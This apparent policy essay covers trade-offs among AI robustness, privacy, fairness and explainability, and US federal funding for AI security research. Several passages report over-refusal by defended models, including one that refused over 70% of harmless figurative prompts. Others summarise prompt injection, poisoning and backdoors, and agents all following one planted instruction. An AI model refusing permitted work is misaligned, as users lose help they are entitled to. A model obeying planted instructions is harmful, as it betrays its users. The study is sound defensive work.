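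When defences make a language model less useful, it is usually because the model refuses harmless requests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measured this on 250 safe prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. On a Qwen model, a simple reminder to behave responsibly cut attack success by 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals. The ratio was 6.3 for spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, and only 2.9 for the strongest defence, which had several layers. These figures come from fixed attacks, and none of the defences held up well against an adaptive attacker.

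Adversarial training can have the same effect. The model in *CHASE* (2026) refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language or were framed as games or stories. Jailbreaks often use such framings, so the model had learned to refuse them. But *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes open reasoning models more robust "without sacrificing utility", so the loss of utility probably depends on the method.

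### Robustness and privacy

Half of the images in Song and colleagues' membership test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised the success rate from 57.4% to 75.7%. The other five defences they tested also leaked more about the training data than ordinary training did.

Adversarial training causes the leak by making the model give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the model. The 8/255 model withstood attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of its test images. So if an outsider attacks a photograph and the model stays confident, the photograph was probably in the training data.

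Later work confirmed the effect on image models but found exceptions. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) found that adversarial training makes a model memorise many images that ordinary training does not, but makes little difference for images that were already at high risk. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proved that, in a simple setting, adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the attacks and the amount of training data. More data might therefore reduce this leak as well as the loss of accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large language model.

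The 2026 face recognition study *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found a conflict between privacy and robustness that more data may not resolve. It examined attackers who have a model's parameters and try to reconstruct a recognisable face for each person in the training data. Among defences meant to limit what the model stores, each percentage-point drop in the attacker's success rate came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 percentage points in robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change.

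The researchers' explanation is that robust models rely on patterns people can see, the same patterns an attacker needs to reconstruct a face. To test this, they reversed adversarial training so that the model learned fragile patterns instead. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became easier to fool.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjectured in *SoK* that memorisation and overfitting explain most side effects of this kind. This explanation fits the membership results but not the reconstruction results. When the face-recognition researchers shuffled the training labels, the network memorised nearly the whole dataset, yet attackers could not reconstruct the faces.

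Private training may also weaken robustness, because the noise it adds leaves random components in the parameters that an attacker can exploit. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved an upper limit on error under attack that rises with the noise. In their tests on handwritten digits, adding more blank space around each digit reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% without an attack and from 95% to 1% under attack. They gave no figures for the same networks trained without privacy, so these results don't show how much of the drop the noise caused.

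### Privacy and accuracy for small groups

In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that differentially private training, which limits each record's influence, can reduce accuracy most for groups with little data. Their tests included guessing sex and age from photographs of faces.

Clipping, the step that shortens long gradients, causes much of the harm. Suppose a batch has 90 loan applications from the north, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 from the south, each with a gradient of length 4 because the model predicts them badly. The southern applications contribute 40 of the total length of 130, or 31%. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 cuts that share to 10%, so the model learns less from the southern applications, which it already predicts badly.

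The added noise then does more damage to the weaker signal. In Xu and Chen's upper limit on a group's error, the part due to noise is proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · F),

where Λ is larger if clipping shortens the group's gradients less, γ is the group's share of the data, and F is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise. If Λ and F are equal, this part is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the data as for one with 90%.

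*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) retested the 2019 finding on six datasets at an ε of 5. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. An earlier study had suggested that the gap appears mainly because researchers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Choosing new settings for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated privacy's effect on the gap in only one. Trying many settings also leaks some information about the data.

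The result also depends on how developers measure fairness. On an income-prediction dataset, private training widened the gap between groups in accuracy but not in area under the ROC curve. A narrow gap can mean that very strong privacy has made the model's answers nearly random for everyone.

Better methods can reduce the harm. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a method that stops an automatic clipping limit from falling too low, and this improved accuracy for the worst-served class. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), privacy hurt minorities when developers modelled each group separately, but had no visible effect with one simpler method.

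Pretraining on public data also helps, if the public data resemble the private data. Xu and Chen privately fine-tuned a network pretrained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 91% accuracy on similar images. When they rotated the fine-tuning and test images by 67.5 degrees, accuracy fell to 37%. This matters for fairness because public datasets cover some populations much better than others. More than 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States, and only 3% from China and India together.

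Evidence from large language models is indirect. VaultGemma's large loss in general knowledge suggests that private training also makes models of that size worse at learning rare information, but this result doesn't show how accuracy differs between groups of people.

### Robustness and equal error rates

Adversarial training reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. Han Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a robust CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 93% of ordinary car photographs but only 65% of cats. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so a shortage of cat photographs can't explain the gap. Some classes are harder to separate from their neighbours, and requiring a safety margin around every image makes this worse.

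The same could happen to groups of people, for example if a face-recognition system is worse at telling some faces apart. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that correcting unfairness can move a model's decision boundary closer to the training examples, so an attacker needs a smaller change to cross it. The correction can also make the model memorise more about small groups, which exposes those people to membership inference.

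The refusals in *CHASE* are a recent example of unequal errors in language models. A novelist would get these refusals far more often than someone asking factual questions. But the test compared types of prompt, so it doesn't show whether robust training treats users of different backgrounds unequally.

### Explanations and secrecy

The 2020 report asked researchers working on defences against reconnaissance to study how those defences affect a system's "ability to explain". Explanations can make a model easier to copy. Copying the bank's loan model takes 21 queries if the bank returns only a probability, but it can take just one if the bank also explains each decision by listing how much every input added to the score. The first input adds w₁x₁, and the applicant knows x₁, so dividing by it gives the weight w₁. An application with no zeros in it reveals all 20 weights this way, and the probability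 then gives the constant b.

An explanation of a neural network's decision describes the network's behaviour only near one input, so someone trying to copy the network would need many explanations. But explanations can also help with membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data. Cresswell notes that a common type of explanation fits a simple model around the applicant's record, and that this model can look different if the network was trained on that record. Adding noise protects the record but gives the same applicant a different explanation each time.

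The dispute over hidden reasoning traces is the current version of this conflict, because the traces help both people who want to distill a model and users who supervise an agent.

A bank can limit the conflict by giving applicants less detail than auditors. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and a reason such as "too much debt for your income" reveals far less than a list of each factor's exact contribution. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can see the full list.

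### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Some defences help with more than one problem. Differential privacy, for example, limits the influence of a record planted by an attacker as much as that of a genuine one. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied this to several records at once. If δ is zero and an attacker changes k records, then for any outcome

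Pr[outcome with poison] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[outcome without poison].

The proof works by changing one record at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. With ten poisoned records and an ε of 0.1, the limit is e¹, or about 2.7. If honest training had a 1% chance of producing a model that approves a certain fraudster, the attacker could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. For the same ten records, an ε of 2 gives a limit of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which offers no protection. Even an ε of 1, which NIST's draft guidelines called strong privacy, allows a factor of about 22,000.

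An attacker needs at least (ln τ)/ε records to make an outcome τ times as likely. Raising an outcome's probability from 1% to near certainty takes at least 47 records at an ε of 0.1, but at an ε of 2 the guarantee rules out only attacks with fewer than three. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their models with 250 documents. Preventing that many documents from making an outcome more than 2.7 times as likely would require an ε of 0.004. A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further.

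In practice, private training may resist poisoning better than the theorem guarantees. The attacks that Ma and colleagues tried against simple private models did less damage than it allows. A stronger attack might do more, so a developer can't rely on the extra resistance.

The same inequality can expose false privacy claims, and *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses poisoning to do this. If ten poisoned records raise an outcome's probability from 1% to 50%, and δ is zero, then ε must be at least (ln 50)/10, or about 0.39.

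*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to certify models against an attacker who changes both the training data and the later input, as a backdoor attack does. It treats private training and the noise added in randomised smoothing as two steps of one random process. It then adds up their effects using privacy accounting that tracks the smallest δ for every ε instead of relying on a single (ε, δ) pair. The tests used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so the method is still far from being demonstrated on large language models.

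### Proved conflicts and avoidable ones

Researchers have proved only a few of these conflicts, and under narrow conditions. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed data with one strong feature that predicts the right label 95% of the time and many weak features that, combined, are almost always right. An attacker can reverse all the weak features with tiny changes to the input. On such data, any classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

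Accuracy and robustness may not conflict on real photographs. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images of different classes always differ by more than 50 steps in at least one colour value. A change of 8 steps can't turn an image of one class into an image of another, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images. Training methods have not yet produced one, but the remaining loss of accuracy is not a proven limit and is a reason to improve the methods.

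*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Rachel Cummings and colleagues that no algorithm can combine differential privacy, exact fairness and useful accuracy. When the privacy parameter δ is zero, a private algorithm that can produce a model from one dataset must have some chance of producing it from any other. If all its models must be exactly fair, each must therefore be fair on every possible dataset, and only trivial models are, such as one that approves everyone. Allowing a small gap between groups removes the contradiction, and Cummings and colleagues gave an algorithm that allows such a gap.

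### Grants that fund one property at a time

Researchers funded to improve only robustness or only privacy would have no reason to measure the harm to the other. Under a robustness grant, the 2019 model trained at 8/255 would count as a success, although training it that way made membership guesses much more reliable. Under a privacy grant, reversed adversarial training could count as a success for protecting faces, even though the resulting model is easier to fool.

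Funders could require grantees to test the same finished model for ordinary accuracy, robustness, membership leaks and errors by group, and to publish the results that got worse. Cresswell proposes shared datasets for such tests that include small groups and private details. A public laboratory could run the most expensive tests, such as strong membership tests, for everyone. Funders should drop tests that don't apply, such as privacy tests on a road-sign classifier trained on public photographs of signs, which reveal little private information.

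Some grants should pay for measuring these conflicts. Two obvious open questions are whether robust training makes language models leak more about which records were in their training data, and whether private training makes them less accurate for small groups. Researchers could start on both with models small enough to train many times.

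## Federal plans, programmes, test beds and money since 2019

The 2020 workshop reports contained no budget, so federal agencies had to decide which parts of the agenda to fund. They have kept most of the work on poisoned data and adversarial inputs, but the main programme for AI security no longer covers fairness or the privacy of training data.

### Two cybersecurity research plans

US law requires a new plan for federal cybersecurity research every four years. The National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) came out that December, between the workshop and its reports. It made AI one of six priorities and listed much the same attacks as the workshop participants, including poisoned datasets, backdoors, crafted inputs and attempts to infer a model's training data. It called for formal methods to verify robustness during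 both training and use, tamper-resistant storage for training data, and a search for weaknesses in AI chips. It also called for simulations of attackers' and defenders' strategies to avoid "endless attack-defense cycles". The plan included only one sentence on fairness, about guarding against bias without compromising privacy.

In 2023, the National Science and Technology Council replaced its 2019 plan with a new *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The council called existing defences brittle and blamed weak testing methods and researchers' focus on individual attacks. It wanted a standard way to assess the security of the most advanced models, formal methods that work on large models, and a theory of how robust a model can be.

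The 2023 plan covers only the safety, security and resilience of AI. It refers readers to the separate national AI research plan, updated that May, for fairness, privacy, accountability and explainability. It still treats privacy as a security problem, with a call for ways to stop attackers from reconstructing training data, but it does not treat fairness as one. This split avoided duplicate work but separated properties that affect one another. For example, neither plan would fully cover a study of whether robust training harms small groups.

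### From the AI Action Plan to the 2028 budget

In April 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on a new national AI research plan. The AI Action Plan, published that July, said the research plan would prioritise interpretability, control and robustness. It also told DARPA to lead a programme on the same three subjects, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The programme became AI Forge.

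The White House also sends agencies an annual memo on research budget priorities. Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, listed "AI adversarial robustness, resilience, and security" among the areas of emphasis for basic AI research. They also wanted better ways to measure reliability and robustness, but gave no funding amounts. They criticised earlier research spending for being "weighed down" by diversity, equity and inclusion.

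The next memo, in Kratsios and Vought's *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), makes a central priority of the Genesis Mission, a programme meant to double the productivity of US research within ten years by applying AI to science. The memo was an annex to a longer report on science policy (White House, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The memo directs agencies to favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do. AI security researchers can use this test to argue for funding if they can show that companies would not do the work.

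The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) similarly says the government should bear more of the cost of meeting critical security needs where companies have less reason to invest. It names AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield advantage, along with undersea and space technology. It also repeats the Action Plan's call for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where critical infrastructure operators would share information on threats to AI.

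The strategy's section on resilience recommends duplicating important functions across systems that don't share the same weaknesses. Its main example is nuclear weapons, but the idea applies directly to AI. The 2020 report's advice to combine a car's cameras with radar and lidar follows the same rule.

### GARD, SABER and Dioptra

DARPA announced its main programme on adversarial inputs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019, the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI. GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and realistic tests.

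In December 2021 the GARD teams released their evaluation tools to the public:

- Armory, a test platform by the company Two Six, runs a model, an attack and a defence together in a software container with fixed settings, so that another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. Its scenarios include speech recognition, satellite images and simulated driving.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had started before GARD, is a library of attacks and defences that work with the common machine-learning software.
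- APRICOT, by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, consists of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken at different distances and angles.
- Google contributed teaching material on how to test a defence properly.

These tools addressed a weakness in earlier research, where many published defences had failed because of poor testing. GARD did not achieve its goal of a general defence. Even on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's options are much narrower than in GARD's scenarios, the best model fails on about a quarter of the images. In 2024 the Pentagon planned to pass the programme's results to its Chief Digital and AI Office, which could use them to test military systems.

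SABER, a DARPA programme from 2025, runs the tests outside the laboratory. It is meant to build a red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years. The team combines adversarial patches, poisoned data and stolen models with conventional hacking and electronic warfare.

SABER's work could supply the missing evidence on how laboratory results relate to real risk. Suppose a sticker fools a vehicle's classifier in 85% of laboratory tests. In the field, there may be only a 50% chance that the attacker knows which model the vehicle uses, a 50% chance that the sticker comes into view in time, and a 40% chance that no other sensor overrides the camera. If these chances are independent, the attack works about 8.5% of the time. A red team can measure the chance of each step succeeding and find the easiest step to block. However, the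 military has good reasons to keep the weaknesses of particular weapons secret, so civilian developers may learn more from SABER's methods than from its results.

NIST's test bed, Dioptra, serves a wider group of users. NIST released the first full version in July 2024, after President Biden had called for AI testing environments in an order. Dioptra is free software that runs chosen attacks on a model, such as evasion or poisoning, and records every setting and result. A hospital could use it to compare how much accuracy two image classifiers lose under the same attack. TechCrunch reported that, at its release, Dioptra worked only on models that users could download and run themselves, so it couldn't test the leading commercial models, which are available only through their developers' interfaces.

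### Grants to universities and laboratories

NSF's largest early investment in this field was the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which received almost $10 million over five years from 2018. Its director, Patrick McDaniel, later chaired the College Park workshop. In 2023 NSF and private donors started a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, including how they behave under unfamiliar conditions.

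More recent grants often focus on a single use of AI. In September 2026 NSF gave Indiana University $1.18 million to look for weaknesses in the open models that many scientists now rely on (Darth Sahara, *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, 2026). The Energy Department is paying for research to protect AI that detects faults and makes split-second decisions in the power grid (University of Arkansas, *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI*, 2026). The department also runs Lawrence Livermore, where Bartoldson and colleagues trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model of 2024.

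Grants for particular uses make it easier to define the attacker. On a power grid, engineers know which measurements an intruder could falsify and which false readings would contradict the laws of physics. But the results are harder to apply elsewhere, because a defence that relies on the physics of a grid can't protect a chatbot.

### Why AI Forge exists

NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge in June 2026. In its guide to the programme, DARPA justifies public funding by pointing to the gap between what AI companies sell and what the military needs. Military AI may have to work with old equipment, pass strict certification and make life-or-death decisions faster than people can supervise them. DARPA argues that research on these problems gets too little money because it has no immediate commercial payoff.

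Matthew Marge, who runs AI Forge at DARPA, says companies have the large models and computing power, while universities do deep research and train the next generation. Some risky projects need both, so the programme is meant to bring them together. It funds the university teams, and companies contribute models and expertise.

DARPA chose the research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In 2019, many of the participants were academics, and Google was the only large AI developer among them. DARPA's description of the 2026 workshop doesn't mention any universities, although they will do the research.

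### The five challenges on adversarial robustness

The first guide contains 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The first robustness challenge concerns *compromised training data*. DARPA wants methods that limit the influence of suspect data, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned files. Each proposal must state which stage of training the attacker targets.

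The second challenge is to protect *interactive systems from adaptive attackers*, especially AI systems that send thousands of probes per second. At 1,000 probes per second, an attack that works once in 200 attempts succeeds in a fifth of a second on average. DARPA therefore wants defences that recognise a series of probes and make the attack more expensive. For example, if the system blocks an account after 20 probes and a new account costs $5, the attacker needs about ten accounts per success, which cost $50. If verification raised the price of an account to $500, each success would cost about $5,000.

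The third challenge calls for ways that *groups of agents* can cooperate even when an attacker controls some members. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since around 1980. Leslie Lamport and colleagues proved that computers exchanging unsigned messages can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, so a group of ten can tolerate three. This result helps only if attackers can't easily take over many members at once. Ten agents that run on the same model may all follow the same planted instruction, and then no voting rule can protect the group. Research on AI agents therefore has to measure how often they fail together, which the classic result takes as given.

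The fourth challenge is to secure *models that keep learning in use*, where slow poisoning is the main danger. The fifth is *credible benchmarking*, and progress on the other four depends on it. It means testing how a system performs under adaptive attack, reliably enough for an official to base a certification on the results. DARPA wants the tests to be repeatable and their assumptions about the attacker to be stated.

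### What changed from the 2020 list

The table shows which of AI Forge's 15 original challenges come closest to each item on the 2020 agenda.

| 2020 agenda | Closest challenges in AI Forge |
|---|---|
| Secure training | Compromised training data, continual learning, records of origin |
| Adversarial inputs | Interactive systems, groups of agents |
| Reconnaissance | Interactive systems, which includes probing |
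| Verifying robustness | Credible benchmarking, predictive evaluation |
| Building systems that tolerate a faulty model | Secure sandboxing for agents |
| Verifying privacy of training data | None |
| Verifying fairness | None |

The guide's introduction does mention privacy boundaries, and the sandboxing challenge includes stopping agents from leaking secrets between classification levels. These cover data an agent handles while working, but not the data a model was trained on. Military models can leak training data too. For example, a model trained on intelligence reports could reveal to a less trusted user that a particular report exists.

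The omission means that university researchers can't expect the largest new joint programme to pay for work on privacy or fairness, or for studies of how robustness affects them. The government still funds both subjects elsewhere. NSF pays for privacy audits at Penn State, and NIST measures how face-recognition errors differ between groups.

A second list appeared within months in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the website of GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. It has nine challenges and a new group called AI assurance. Only two of the challenges concern adversarial robustness. One is about preserving a mission against adaptive adversaries, and the other is about keeping AI secure and available after a compromise. Poisoned training data and groups of agents no longer have their own challenges, though both could fit under the new headings.

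DARPA plans to revise the list every six months to keep up with the technology. That schedule suits research on prompt injection, where attacks change quickly, better than slower subjects such as poisoning, where a university that hires a doctoral student needs a commitment of several years.

### How the projects work

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities on 1 June to describe their research within three weeks. DARPA says nearly 130 responded. The notice described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year.

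According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university may submit one proposal per cycle, with a summary of up to five pages on a single challenge. A council chooses some teams to present in person or online, and the winners get a 12-month contract. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. Teams are expected to publish their results under a permissive open-source licence so other universities and companies can use them.

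In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads. If overheads add 50% to direct costs, that leaves $1 million for salaries, students and travel, which would pay for perhaps five to eight people for a year.

Teams also get cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, and have to estimate how much they need. The programme has set no fixed limit per project and has not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how large an experiment it would support.

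In late August the platform listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December, so AI Forge can't yet be judged on its research.

### What the government spends

No official total exists for federal spending on AI security. NITRD's annual budget reports have one category for AI and another for cybersecurity and privacy, and a grant on poisoned training data could fall under either. DARPA has invested more than $2 billion in AI for national security since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, according to *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. The agency doesn't say how much of this went to security, and the campaign also covered areas like reasoning and learning. The table lists some smaller amounts that are easier to attribute to AI security.

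| Programme or recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, from 2018 | Almost $10 million over five years | Attacks on machine learning and defences |
| NSF programme on safe learning systems, 2023 | $20 million, partly from private donors | Safety, including under unfamiliar conditions |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Tests and guidance |
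| National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024 | $9 million | Access to the internal signals of large open models |
| Kitware, for AI Quantified, 2025 | $3.7 million | Testing mathematical guarantees |
| Indiana University, 2026 | $1.18 million | Weaknesses in open scientific models |
| AI Forge, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million per project | Any of the 15 challenges |

These figures show that a project usually receives a few million dollars. Adding them up would not give a useful total, because the list is incomplete and some programmes also cover other subjects.

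The institute that became CAISI was small for its duties. At $250,000 per specialist, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Britain started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million. CAISI has since taken on tests of Chinese models, evaluations of agent hijacking and a part in AI Forge.

Budget requests are a poor guide to what agencies will receive. For fiscal 2026, the President asked Congress to cut NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress gave it $8.75 billion. For fiscal 2027, he requested $1.5 trillion for defence and a 10% cut to other discretionary programmes, with AI among the priorities, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. If Congress followed the request, AI security research would depend more on the military, even if total spending on it stayed the same, because DARPA is funded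 from the defence budget while NSF and NIST are not.

### Would companies pay for this anyway?

AI companies already pay for a lot of security research. Anthropic built classifiers against jailbreaks, OpenAI hardened its browser agent, and Google DeepMind helped develop CaMeL and published the design. They have a strong commercial reason to do this work, because few businesses will buy an agent that a stranger's email can take over. Federal funding for the same research could replace private spending instead of adding to it.

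DARPA's argument is stronger for work whose benefits a company can't keep to itself. Suppose a set of tests for AI agents costs $10 million to build and would save each of eight developers $3 million. Together they would save $24 million, but none would build the tests alone. The developers could share the cost, but each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A public agency can avoid this problem by paying for the tests and releasing them to everyone, as DARPA did with GARD's tools.

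Companies also have little reason to publish evidence against their own products or to keep testing a defence they already sell. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped break 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so industry can produce such work. But companies decide what to release, so buyers can't depend on them to publish it.

AI Forge may include some challenges that AI companies would have paid to work on themselves. Eight AI companies helped to choose the challenges, and DARPA tells companies that they can use the "brainpower" of university researchers through the programme. DARPA could reduce this risk by asking the companies to contribute money to projects that mainly improve their own products.

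### Robust models or secure systems

Some specialists think ordinary cybersecurity deserves priority. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks. An intruder who can alter a sensor's data doesn't need to fool the sensor with a specially designed sticker, and one who steals the model's parameters can prepare white-box attacks. Good access controls would hinder both intruders, and engineers already know how to build them, but nobody knows how to make a large model fully robust.

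But several of the most serious attacks don't require a break-in, because the model receives the harmful data through a channel that is supposed to be open. Anyone can publish poisoned text on the web, send an email with planted instructions or put a sticker on a road sign. A company with perfect network security could still lose its customers' files if its AI agent reads such an email.

The two approaches can overlap, as in CaMeL, which protects an imperfect model with methods from conventional security. The 2020 report called for this kind of protection under its heading on engineering trustworthy systems, and so far such protection has given agents stronger guarantees than training has.

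In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and chance of progress. Oversight of agents and tests for dangerous abilities were among the highest rated. The survey is useful for finding neglected subjects, but it records opinions, and specialists may favour their own fields. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) similarly calls for research on how models behave, the security of AI hardware, and a world with many advanced agents.

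A funder can often decide where to spend money on securing a particular system by asking what an attacker must do first. If the attack requires stolen passwords or access to a server, protecting those better is probably the cheapest defence. If the attacker only has to publish a web page, the money should go to the model and to limits on what it can do.

### Should defence needs set the agenda?

Military sponsorship has advantages because the sponsors have money, face real adversaries, are willing to wait for results and need systems that work under attack. Their research can also help civilians, since companies and universities can use GARD's tools freely and AI Forge requires similarly open results.

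The military shares only some of its problems with everyone else, though. An army can vet the people who use its models and keep the models on closed networks, while a bank has to accept applications from strangers. An army may tolerate many false alarms if the alternative is losing an aircraft, but a chatbot that refuses a tenth of harmless questions will lose its users. A bank also has legal duties towards the people in its training data that the operator of a missile-defence system doesn't have, so a programme designed around military missions will naturally give less weight to those people.

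Defence rules also limit who can take part. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead an AI Forge project, although other foreign researchers can join a team with approval. National laboratories can't participate, which excludes groups such as the one at Livermore.

NSF's role in AI Forge gives civilian science some influence, but 11 of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists are defence or intelligence bodies. The other two are NSF and CAISI. Civilian agencies would have to fund research on fairness and training data themselves, from the part of the budget that the President has proposed to cut.

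### Can universities study the most advanced models?

The main obstacle is money for computing. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning tests had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²² operations. A good AI chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 14,000 hours to do this, at a cost of $35,000 if each hour costs $2.50. An AI Forge team could afford dozens of these runs if the programme approved the computing. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government, would cost about 5,000 times as much, or $175 million.

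Universities can't train such models, but they can attack the finished ones through the same interfaces customers use. That access is enough for work on jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction, but not for studying why an attack works, which requires the model's internal signals, or for testing a defence that changes the training. Companies can suspend the accounts of researchers who break their rules, and in 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for legal and technical protection for independent testers. AI Forge's model credits would reduce the cost of this research, but researchers also need permission to attack the models and publish what they find.

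Open models give researchers full access, and the National Deep Inference Fabric lets them examine large ones without owning the chips needed to run them. Kratsios and Vought also want federal computing to be easier for students and small teams to use, and to include secure data centres for sensitive work. In 2023, a national task force proposed a much larger effort, a shared research resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. NSF began a pilot version in 2024 with computing and other support from companies and agencies.

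Universities have contributed a good deal without training the largest models. ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, which CAISI and several developers have used to test agents, and academic groups wrote most of the leading verification tools. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about undetectable backdoors needed no computing. Universities have more trouble checking whether a result from a small model holds for a large one, because a company or a public laboratory has to rerun the experiment. A grant for the small-scale work could include a commitment from one of them to do so.
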